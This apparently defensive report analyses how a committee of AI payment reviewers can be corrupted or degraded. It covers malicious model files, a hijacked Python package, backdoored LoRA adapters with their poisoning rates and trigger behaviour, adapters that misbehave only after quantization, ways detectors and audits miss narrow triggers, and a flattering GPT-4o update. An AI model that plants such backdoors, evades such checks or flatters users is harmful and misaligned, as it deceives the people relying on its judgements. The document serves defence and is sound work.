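An adapter is a file of weights added to a base model, and it is usually trained with LoRA. Where the base model multiplies its input by a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model multiplies it by W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, W contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% of that number. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and are quick to download. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public hubs, the websites where people share models, host hundreds of thousands of adapters.

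The company may then merge the adapter into the base model by storing W + BA as one file. It may also quantize the weights, rounding each to one of a few values so the model needs less memory. Finally, it loads the model into serving software, which passes requests to the model and returns its answers.

| Step | Who could alter the result | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The developer, the hub, or anyone with access to their accounts | Whether the file matches the one the developer published |
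| Fine-tuned model | Whoever chose the data or ran the training | The data and training records, but only if it did the work itself |
| Adapter | Its author, or anyone with the author's password | The adapter's weights and behaviour, but rarely its training data |
| Merged model | Whoever merged the files | Whether a fresh merge of trusted files gives the same result |
| Quantized copy | Whoever quantized the model or supplied the tool | Whether the quantized copy behaves like the original |
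| Serving software | The maintainers, or anyone who can publish under their name | Whether the release matches the public source code |

If the company uses a provider's hosted model instead, the provider carries out all these steps and the company can't see them. The company has no file to inspect and can only test the model's answers.

An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly, without training. This may now be less of a threat. Li and colleagues compared attacks under the same conditions for their survey of fine-tuning security, and found that weight edits which had worked on earlier models had less effect on recent open ones.

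### Code that runs when a model loads

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include commands unrelated to the model. Loading the file may therefore run an attacker's code before the model answers any questions.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, the largest hub, has hosted numerous malicious repositories that exploit pickle files. Hugging Face scans uploads against lists of permitted and forbidden operations, but such lists are never complete. Scanners can also have bugs, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a report that bugs in one of them, Picklescan, let malicious models through. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a way to detect malicious files by what they do when they run. The work found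 four real malware samples, which the researchers reported to Hugging Face.

A safer format called safetensors stores only the weights, with their names and dimensions, so loading such a file runs no code from it. An attacker can still put code in the Python programs that some repositories require users to run to build an unusual model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines this risk across model-hosting sites. An attacker can also target the conversion of old files to safetensors. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load pickle files, cites research on hijacking Hugging Face's conversion service.

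Harmful code can do more damage to a committee than a corrupted vote. If it runs on the computer that counts the votes, it can change the total even when eight members are honest. Every limit on how many corrupted members a vote can withstand holds only if the count is trustworthy. The company should therefore run each member in isolation, without access to the counting program or to passwords. Backdoored weights in a safetensors file can change only the answers of the members that load them, but isolation does not prevent this.

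### What a hash or a signature proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so if the company's file has the hash that the developer published, it is almost certainly identical to the developer's file. A digital signature also shows that someone with the developer's secret key approved the file.

Checking a file's hash and signature can reveal that someone swapped it on the hub or during the download. These checks can't show that the developer's original file was sound, because a backdoored adapter also has a valid hash and its author can sign it.

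Attackers with stolen credentials can also publish malicious files under a supplier's name. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages (*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked*, 2026). FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, found that the code stole credentials and spread to clusters of servers. One version took effect only when a program imported the package, while the other only had to be installed (Willison, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, 2026). PyPI quarantined the package within hours. The OECD's AI incident entry, *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), attributes the attack to a group called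 TeamPCP.

The malicious versions came through the official account, so checking who had published them would have revealed nothing. Comparing them with LiteLLM's public source code would have helped, since neither had a matching release there, and so would refusing automatic updates. *LiteLLM* (janetteguzman, 2026), a notice on an HP forum, relays the maintainers' statement that their official ready-to-run image, which used fixed versions of all its components, was unaffected. According to the same notice, the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the maintainers used when building the package.

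These accounts describe stolen credentials, not altered answers. However, a package like LiteLLM handles every question and answer, so a malicious version could also rewrite votes. If the payment committee calls all nine models through it, all nine votes depend on that package, even if nine different companies supply the models.

The malicious files on Hugging Face also used harmful code to attack their victims, but the evidence on backdoored adapters comes from researchers who built them for experiments. Backdoored weights may be rare outside the laboratory, or they may go unnoticed, because a model that wrongly approves one supplier's invoices leaves no suspicious program for a scanner to find.

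### Backdoored adapters

Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, to label texts as prompt injections or as harmless. A company might well place such a filter in front of its committee. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones in the training data. The poisoned examples were injections labeled "harmless" that began with a trigger, a citation of one particular internet standard.

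| Poisoned examples | Triggered injections labelled harmless | Accuracy on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 97% |
| 15 | 31% | 95% |
| 19 | 56% | 95% |
| 23 | 92% | 96% |
| 25 | 100% | 96% |

The middle three rows are averages of three training runs, and the others come from single runs. The backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples, equal to 4.2% of the clean data, and did not show up in ordinary accuracy. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the same model needed fewer poisoned examples. Five gave a success rate of 58%, and by 15 the attack nearly always worked.

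The adapter also responded to phrases it had never seen in training. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other standards in the same series worked as triggers 96% of the time, while citations of other organizations' standards in the same form worked only 17% of the time. The model had learned to respond to the name of the series rather than to citations of standards in general. An adapter for a small Llama model, trained on the same data, responded to almost any text that began with the same common word as the trigger.

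Lelle used this tendency to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. The test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the phrase changes the label to "harmless". In a backdoored adapter a few phrases change the label often, while in a clean one hardly any phrase has an effect. The test separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, even without the exact trigger, as long as the list included phrases from the same series. Without such phrases, it found 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on which of two measures was used, and missed only weak backdoors. Four clean adapters are too few to show how often the test raises false alarms. The test also depends on guessing the right sort of phrase. With a different trigger, made of ordinary English words, one of the two measures failed completely.

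Other tests inspect the weights without running the model. Lelle found that poisoned adapters changed some parts of the small Qwen model much more than others, and measuring this unevenness was enough to identify every poisoned adapter. On the larger Qwen model, the same measure did little better than chance, because random differences between training runs were larger than the effect of poisoning.

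Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They calculated 20 numbers from each adapter, including measures of how much a single pattern dominated its weights, and trained a separate detector for each of three small models. Each detector correctly classified all 50 poisoned and all 50 benign adapters in its test. But the poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger in training and testing, and the researchers assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

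Fifty benign adapters are also too few to show that a detector is accurate enough for a hub that wants to screen every upload. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still have a 61% chance of passing such a test with no false alarms. If one adapter in a thousand is poisoned, that detector would raise about ten false alarms for every real backdoor. A company choosing a single adapter for its committee can tolerate more false alarms and reject anything that looks suspicious.

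### An adapter that misbehaves only after quantization

A company may test an adapter thoroughly on a full-precision base model and then deploy it on a quantized one, whose weights have been rounded. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that an attacker can exploit this difference. They trained adapters that behave normally on the full-precision model but give wrong answers to a chosen class of inputs once the model is quantized.

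Quantization rounds the weights, which changes each one slightly, and anyone can measure these changes on a public model. The adapter learns a trigger that combines these changes with the subject of the input, so the text needs no odd phrase. The attacker doesn't change the base model or need to know exactly how the company will quantize it. The table shows how often the adapters gave the attacker's answer on the chosen inputs.

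| Task and planted error | Full precision | Across five quantization methods |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter: "unsafe" becomes "safe" | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% |
| Financial text: "negative" becomes "neutral" | 1.3% | 94.3–100% |
| Choice of tool: one function replaces another | 0% | 88.0–97.6% |

The content filter's 7.3% rate was ordinary error, since the rate was the same for the unmodified adapter. The weights showed no sign of tampering either, because their overall size and structure were nearly identical to those of the unmodified adapter.

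Training used these five methods, each with one setting. The attack was less reliable with other settings, and in the worst case the content filter gave the attacker's answer 24.7% of the time. With 4-bit tools not used in training, the attack succeeded 40% to 78% of the time across the three adapters. With 8-bit quantization, which rounds the weights less, it succeeded only 12% to 16% of the time.

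The company can defend itself by testing the model in the form it will run. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose testing the adapter on both the full-precision base and the quantized one, using the same questions with known answers. For each type of question, the company measures the share of answers that were right before quantization and wrong after it, and rejects the adapter if that share exceeds a set tolerance. This test caught the malicious adapters in at least 99% of trials with every method and rejected the benign ones in at most 4%.

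A narrower attack might pass the audit. With 60 test questions of each type and the 12.5% tolerance that Li, Zhu and colleagues used for the content filter, the audit rejects the adapter only if at least eight right answers become wrong. If the backdoor affects one supplier's invoices and only two of the 60 test invoices come from that supplier, the audit will accept the adapter. For large payments, the company could also run a full-precision copy alongside the quantized member and investigate when they disagree. This live check wouldn't depend on choosing the right test invoices.

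Retraining the malicious adapters on the quantized base, with up to 256 trusted examples per task, reduced the attack's average success rate to between 0% and 6%. Setting the smallest weights to zero, a common way to simplify a model, left most of the attack intact.

### What years of backdoor detection achieved

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a project called TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. Competing teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams hadn't seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and is fast but less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backward from suspicious behaviour to an input that would cause it. This takes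 far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the project's most successful approach.

In one of the last rounds, which tested language models, four teams' best detectors perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. But the report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says their size and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection infeasible. These findings are compatible because every trigger in that round was a fixed string of text, and the models came from a known training process. A search for strings can't find a trigger such as the subject of a conversation. Even small changes in the evaluators' training process, such as a different learning rate, could impair the detectors.

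The backdoors in that round also had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and were at worst close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on smaller question-answering models, less reliable backdoors had made little difference to detection.

An unreliable backdoor is less dangerous to a vote. If three of the nine payment reviewers have a backdoor that works 30% of the time, independently for each member, the committee is still right on 93% of triggered requests, compared with 66% if the backdoor always works. The remaining 7% may still be enough for an attacker who can resubmit a rejected invoice many times.

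Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a backdoor. A detector's alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the file.

No method from the project can remove a backdoor with certainty and leave the rest of the model undamaged. A company that finds a backdoor should therefore replace the member with a copy from a trusted source instead of trying to repair it. Combining detectors from different teams also worked better than combining several from one team, so the company has reason to use more than one kind of test.

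### One vote per supplier

A bad file affects every member that loads it, so the number of suppliers can matter more than the number of members. If three suppliers provide three members each and one supplier is compromised, a flat vote, in which every member counts equally, is right on 65.5% of the affected requests.

The company can instead let each supplier's members vote among themselves and then count one vote per supplier. Three honest members who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If one supplier is compromised, both of the others must be right, which happens with probability 0.896² = 0.803.

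The attacker controls one third of the votes under either rule. Grouping helps because the majority within each honest supplier can outvote scattered mistakes before they add to the attacker's votes. If one member from each honest supplier is wrong, the flat vote goes five to four for the wrong answer, but both honest suppliers still return the right one. If each supplier's members always vote alike, as copies of one model nearly do, the benefit disappears and both rules give 0.64.

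When no member is compromised, grouping the models lowers accuracy from 0.980 to 0.970, so it reduces total mistakes only if an attack affects more than about 7% of requests. But when a fraudulent payment carries the trigger, grouping cuts the chance of paying out from 34% to 20%, which may justify many small errors elsewhere.

The sizes of the groups matter too. The table also includes a committee with five members from one supplier, three from another and one from a third.

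| Members per supplier | Compromised supplier | Flat vote | One vote per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | None | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 3, 3, 3 | Any one | 0.655 | 0.803 |
| 5, 3, 1 | None | 0.980 | 0.964 |
| 5, 3, 1 | The largest | 0 | 0.717 |
| 5, 3, 1 | The smallest | 0.944 | 0.844 |

Grouping members by supplier prevents the largest supplier from deciding the vote alone. It also raises the smallest supplier's share of the vote from one ninth to one third, so an attacker has good reason to target the supplier with the weakest security, however few members it provides.

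Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested a similar rule on 17 honest models from eight families, one of which contributed five models. The models answered three sets of questions about images, and their errors were so correlated that Bugaud puts the effective number of voters at 2.5 to 3.6. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of rules that all give more weight to more accurate models or families.

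| Rule | VQAv2 (general questions) | TextVQA (reading text in images) | GQA (reasoning about scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote of all 17 models | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| One weighted vote per family | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| One vote per family, favouring strong families more | 87.19 | 85.27 | 64.27 |
| Vote of all 17, with less weight for large families | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |

Plain family voting did worse than the ordinary weighted vote on two of the three sets. Bugaud highlights family voting's gain of 18 to 26 percentage points on the questions that the best model got right and the majority got wrong, which make up between 1.5% and 6.5% of each set. But the ordinary vote scores zero on those questions by definition, so any rule that sometimes departs from it would recover some of them. On VQAv2, family voting's losses on the far more common questions that the best model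 and the majority both got right slightly exceeded this gain.

Bugaud argues that family voting beats a flat vote when models err together more within families than between them, every family is right more than half the time, and some families are much larger than others. On TextVQA, one family's only model was right 46.4% of the time, and giving that family equal standing diluted the influence of the family with the three best models. Small committees also gain little. In random selections from the pool, family voting beat a flat vote in 17% of cases with three models, 47% with seven and 73% with nine. The payment committee's reason to group its votes is protection against a compromised supplier, since without an attacker it could expect little or no gain from grouping, and a small loss with three equal suppliers.

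Giving less weight to large families was the only rule in the table that helped on all three sets, but it offers less protection. With three equal suppliers it changes nothing, because it reduces every member's weight by the same factor. With suppliers of five, three and one members, and the largest compromised, accuracy in Bugaud's setting is 0.41, because all four remaining members must be right.

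All these rules require the company to know which members belong together. Bugaud's software partly reconstructed the families from the models' errors alone, but a backdoor causes no errors until its trigger appears. The company therefore needs records of which base model, adapter and serving software each member uses. The groups may overlap, since three members can have different base models but the same adapter author. If all nine members depend on one package, they form a single group, and no way of counting their votes will protect the committee from tampering with that package.

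## Members that get worse after deployment

A member can also become unreliable without being attacked. Its provider may introduce a bug, change a default setting or replace the model. A member can also lose track of the facts in a long conversation, without any outside change. In all these cases the company's own program stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to test the member again.

A degraded member counts as corrupted if its new mistakes lean in one direction, but not if they are merely more frequent.

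### Faults in the serving system

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The bugs were in the serving system, the software that sends each request to a machine, runs the model there and picks the words of the reply.

The first bug appeared on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. After one request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too.

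The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed on August 25. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which led to Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code.

The third involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. A hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong tokens, even when the same prompt had worked on the previous request. An older workaround had masked the fault, but engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

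Anthropic began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, and the routing fix did not reach every platform until September 18. Its usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

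Running the same model through different platforms could help a committee, because members that share weights may not share serving faults. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, compared with 16% overall, and the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms.

These estimates for the payment committee assume that a misrouted request turns a member's vote into a coin toss, which is probably too pessimistic given how often Claude recovers. If each of the nine requests has a separate 16% chance of being misrouted, each member is right 75.2% of the time and the committee 95.3%. If all nine requests go to the same server, the committee is right only 90.4% of the time. When members keep a conversation open, sticky routing means the same ones stay faulty. About one committee in six would have at least three such members, and these committees would be right about 90%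 of the time until the conversations ended.

### Changes to prompts and default settings

A provider can weaken a member without changing the model or the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its products (the coding tool Claude Code, a toolkit for building agents, and an assistant called Cowork).

| Change | Purpose | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
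|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | March 4 | April 7 |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | March 26 | April 10 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | Less wordy answers | April 16 | April 20 |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked. In Anthropic's tests, it had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default.

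The second change contained a bug. The software should have deleted the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and it became forgetful and repetitive. A test that opens a new session for each question could never reveal this bug because it never returns to an idle session, just as a test without the trigger misses a backdoor.

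The third change instructed the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. One test in a broader set, run after the complaints, showed that the instruction lowered results by 3%.

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from the staff investigating it, and the code had already passed several human and automated reviews. Finding the cause of that bug alone took more than a week.

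None of this affected customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). A payment committee that used the API with its own prompts would have been unaffected, while one built with the agent toolkit could have had all nine members degraded on the same day. A company can also degrade its own committee. If someone adds "answer briefly" to the system prompt that all nine reviewers share, the reviewers may all skip the same check.

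### Unannounced changes of model or precision

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the existing name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was overly agreeable, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

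OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

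The update scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. On the night of Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the old version. Within five days, users of one model name had therefore used the old version, the new one, and the new one with different instructions.

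OpenAI gives no figures for tasks like payment review, but a similar shift there would be hard to notice. Suppose an update makes all nine reviewers more agreeable, so that the share of legitimate requests each one approves rises from 80% to 90%, but the share of fraudulent requests each one rejects falls from 80% to 60%. The committee then stops 73% of frauds, down from 98%, but if 5% of requests are fraudulent, its overall accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.6%. A manager who watched overall accuracy would conclude that the update had helped, much as OpenAI did from its trial users.

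Providers may also quantize a model to save money, which can lower its quality. Attackers can prepare adapters that misbehave only after quantization. A provider may also replace the model outright. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters. It published the switch in its changelog, but a program that called the old name could have kept running without anyone reading that page.

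Choosing a dated version of a model gives only partial protection. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated versions, and collected 69,600 responses over two months. Each response included a code from OpenAI meant to identify the set-up that produced it. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. A different code may reflect only different hardware or software, so it doesn't prove that the answers differ in quality. But a company can't use these codes to confirm that it is still getting the system it tested. OpenAI has also marked the code field as outdated and left it out of its newer interface.

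### Long conversations

A member may get worse even if its model and settings never change. Suppose a payment reviewer handles a supplier's invoices in one continuing conversation and has to track how much the company still owes. Its context fills up with old invoices and its own earlier answers, some of them wrong.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this with 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory samples and project dates. Each turn reported events and asked a question with one exact answer. In one condition the model saw the whole conversation, and in the other it saw only the new message and a summary of the current facts, which a separate program had calculated correctly.

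| Model | Whole conversation, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions did not cause the decline. In dialogues that stayed easy, the models were right after turn 20 only 10% to 14% of the time when given the whole conversation, but 82% to 86% of the time when given the summary.

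The summary is shorter, omits the model's earlier replies and contains no errors, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most. A smaller experiment with 48 mathematics problems isolated the effect of the replies. The user gave each problem in four to nine pieces, and the model saw either the whole exchange or only the user's messages. Including the model's replies lowered the success rate from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

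The decline was also hard to detect from the answers. Şenol had GPT-4o-mini answer each question of the long dialogues three times. Between the first five turns and the last twenty, its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while the similarity in wording between its three explanations rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between the three final answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, and it rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved. A model that has recorded a wrong balance can reason from it clearly and repeatedly. If the nine payment reviewers are copies of one model and share a transcript, growing agreement among them may therefore be a sign that their accuracy is falling.

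All the models in these experiments are fairly small or old. The experiments excluded a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions were too easy for it, so the collapse may come later or be milder in current leading models. In any case, the remedy is easy to apply. The committee can start a new conversation for each request and put the correct balance from the company's accounting software in the prompt. A summary written by the model would probably work less well, because it could contain the same errors as the conversation.

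### Noticing a change from outside

The obvious way to find a degraded member is to ask it questions with known answers and see whether its score has dropped. This takes more questions than one might expect. Suppose a member's accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁ = p₀ − δ. By a formula that Şenol derives, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has an 80% chance of detecting the fall only if the number of questions n is at least

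((1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁)/δ)²

where σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)), and σ₁ is the same expression for p₁. The table applies this to a member that starts at 80%, again assuming that a misrouted request produces a coin toss.

| Cause | New accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of requests misrouted | 79.8% | about 172,000 |
| A drop of three points, similar to that from the length limits | 77.0% | about 1,140 |
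| 16% of requests misrouted | 75.2% | about 450 |

No ordinary test would have caught the routing bug in its first weeks. Even when the bug was at its peak, a company would have had to ask 450 questions within about an hour to catch it.

A cheaper approach is to look for any change at all, whether or not it affects quality. Some providers return, along with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to detect changes, because almost any change to a model's weights alters them slightly, even for a prompt unrelated to the change.

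1. Send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token of output each time, and record the log probabilities.
2. Do the same again later. The numbers vary a little even if nothing has changed, because they depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing.
3. For each candidate token, average its log probability in the earlier batch and in the later one. The test score S is the average absolute difference between the two, taken over all the tokens.
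4. Shuffle the responses from both batches into two random groups, calculate S again, and repeat many times. If few of the shuffled scores are as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues evaluated log probability tracking on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log probability tracking reached 0.915. An equality test, which compares the text of whole replies to 25 prompts, reached 0.670, and comparing scores on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model hourly for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with the equality test and $332 with the algebra questions.

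They then watched 189 commercial endpoints, each one model offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a committee using nine such endpoints could expect about eight changes a year. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The changes remain suspected because no provider confirmed one. Two that the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. At least one change was probably harmless, because it affected how the tokens appeared as text but not their probabilities.

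The 19 OpenAI endpoints in the study showed no change, while Ristea and Mavroudis collected dozens of codes for every OpenAI model name. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies cover different periods and measure different things. A provider can rotate requests among many machines, each with its own code, while the average output stays the same.

Hourly checks also require a strict threshold. Checking nine members every hour takes 78,840 tests a year, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce almost 4,000 false alarms. In the field study, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only if the score was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

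Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model from its output alone. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the two, and a tiny change in its weights makes it settle on one. The search found such prompts on more than three quarters of 131 endpoints. Sending five of these prompts three times each gave an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method flagged eight changes, including one that Together AI had recorded in its changelog.

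Both of these methods compare a model with its own past, so they can't reveal that a provider served a cheaper copy from the start. For open-weight models, the company can compare the provider's answers with those of its own genuine copy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts to the provider once each and to the genuine copy 100 times each. They score every answer by how predictable its words are to the genuine copy, then note where the provider's answer to each prompt ranks among the genuine copy's answers. If the two models are the same, all ranks are equally likely, so a cluster of ranks at one end suggests a substitute.

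Their main measure was the chance of detecting a substitute, averaged over every share of requests the provider might divert to it. For models stored at 4-bit precision, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64, ahead of the equality test's 0.21 to 0.63. At 8 bits, which changes the model less, neither test scored above 0.16. On commercial services, both tests flagged two providers' versions of a small Llama model as different from the genuine one. The equality test also flagged a Mistral model, but Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each reply.

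An alarm from any of these tests shows that something changed but not whether the member got worse, so the company still has to follow up with known-answer questions. A dishonest provider could also recognize an unusual prompt, such as a lone "x", and send it to the original model. The rank test is harder to evade this way because it uses ordinary prompts.

### What degradation does to the vote

Members that toss coins do much less harm than members that always vote wrong. With two coin-tossers, the committee needs five right votes from the seven healthy members, or four if one coin toss comes out right, or three if both do. Its accuracy is

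0.25 × 0.852 + 0.5 × 0.967 + 0.25 × 0.995 = 0.945,

compared with 0.852 if the same two members always vote wrong.

A small decline in every member can do more harm than two members failing completely. The first column of figures below assumes that no member is corrupted. The second assumes that two members always vote wrong and that the description on the left applies to the rest.

| State of the other members | No corrupted members | Two corrupted members |
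|---|---|---|
| All right 80% of the time | 0.980 | 0.852 |
| Two toss coins, the rest right 80% of the time | 0.945 | 0.686 |
| All right 70% of the time | 0.901 | 0.647 |
| All right 60% of the time | 0.733 | 0.420 |

If each of the nine members drops from 80% to 70% accuracy, the committee's accuracy falls by about eight percentage points, more than twice the loss when two members start answering by coin toss. A decline across all nine is likely when they depend on one provider, and it is harder to notice because no single member stands out. These figures assume independent mistakes. Language models make correlated errors, which would change the figures.

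Degradation also makes the committee more vulnerable to attack. Two corrupted members lower accuracy by 13 points when the other seven work normally, but by 26 points when two of those seven answer by coin toss. A company that chose nine members so that the committee could tolerate two corrupted ones may find that, after a bad update, the committee no longer can, even though the number of corrupted members is the same.

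### When degradation looks like an attack

Suppose three of the nine reviewers, all from the same provider, begin approving invoices that they would have rejected the day before. A faulty update, a tampered model file or a hijacked software package could cause this. Any of these would affect every member that shares the provider on the same day and push them in the same direction. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which X users used a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

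To help distinguish a bad update from an attack, the company can look at who benefits. A bad update will probably affect a kind of task, such as invoices in a foreign currency, regardless of who sent them. An attacker usually wants money to reach a particular account, so approvals that changed for only one supplier are more suspicious. The company can also rerun Monday's requests, which should reveal a general decline but won't reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger. Neither check is conclusive, since an attacker can make a member lenient towards everyone, and an accidental fault may affect only one supplier's unusual invoices.

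The committee can't wait for the answer if it weights its votes. Suppose the three members from that provider were right 95% of the time when the company tested them, and the other six 80%. The log-odds rule gives each of the three a weight of 2.94 and each of the six 1.39. After the change, the three are right only 60% of the time, so each should have a weight of 0.41.

| Rule | Before the change | After, if the three err independently | After, if the three err together |
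|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.997 | 0.836 | 0.600 |
| Equal weights | 0.996 | 0.942 | 0.861 |
| Recalculated weights | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.950 |

Before the change, the weights added only about 0.2 points to the committee's accuracy. Afterwards, keeping the old weights lowers accuracy by at least ten points compared with equal weights. The loss is greatest when the three err together, because their combined weight of 8.83 exceeds the other six members' 8.32. Their votes then decide every request, and the committee's accuracy equals theirs.

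The company can recalculate the weights without knowing whether a fault or an attack caused the change, and it needs few questions to confirm a change this large. If it asks a suspect member ten questions with known answers and acts on three or more mistakes, it will catch a fall in accuracy from 95% to 60% about 83% of the time, and wrongly suspect a healthy member about 1% of the time. The change tests take few resources, so they can run every hour, and the company can ask the ten questions when one of them raises an alarm. The questions should include both fraudulent and legitimate requests, since a reviewer that has become too agreeable would do well on a test made up mostly of invoices that deserve approval.

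## How a corrupted member changes the others' answers in discussion

A corrupted member controls only its own vote when members vote without communicating, but if they discuss the request first, that member can also change how honest members vote. A committee that starts with one corrupted member may therefore end with five wrong votes.

Suppose one of the nine payment reviewers always argues for the wrong answer, and each of the eight honest reviewers is right 80% of the time before the discussion. The table gives the committee's accuracy if some of the honest reviewers that were right switch to the wrong answer during the discussion, either independently or all at once.

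| Chance that a correct honest member switches | Switching independently | Switching together |
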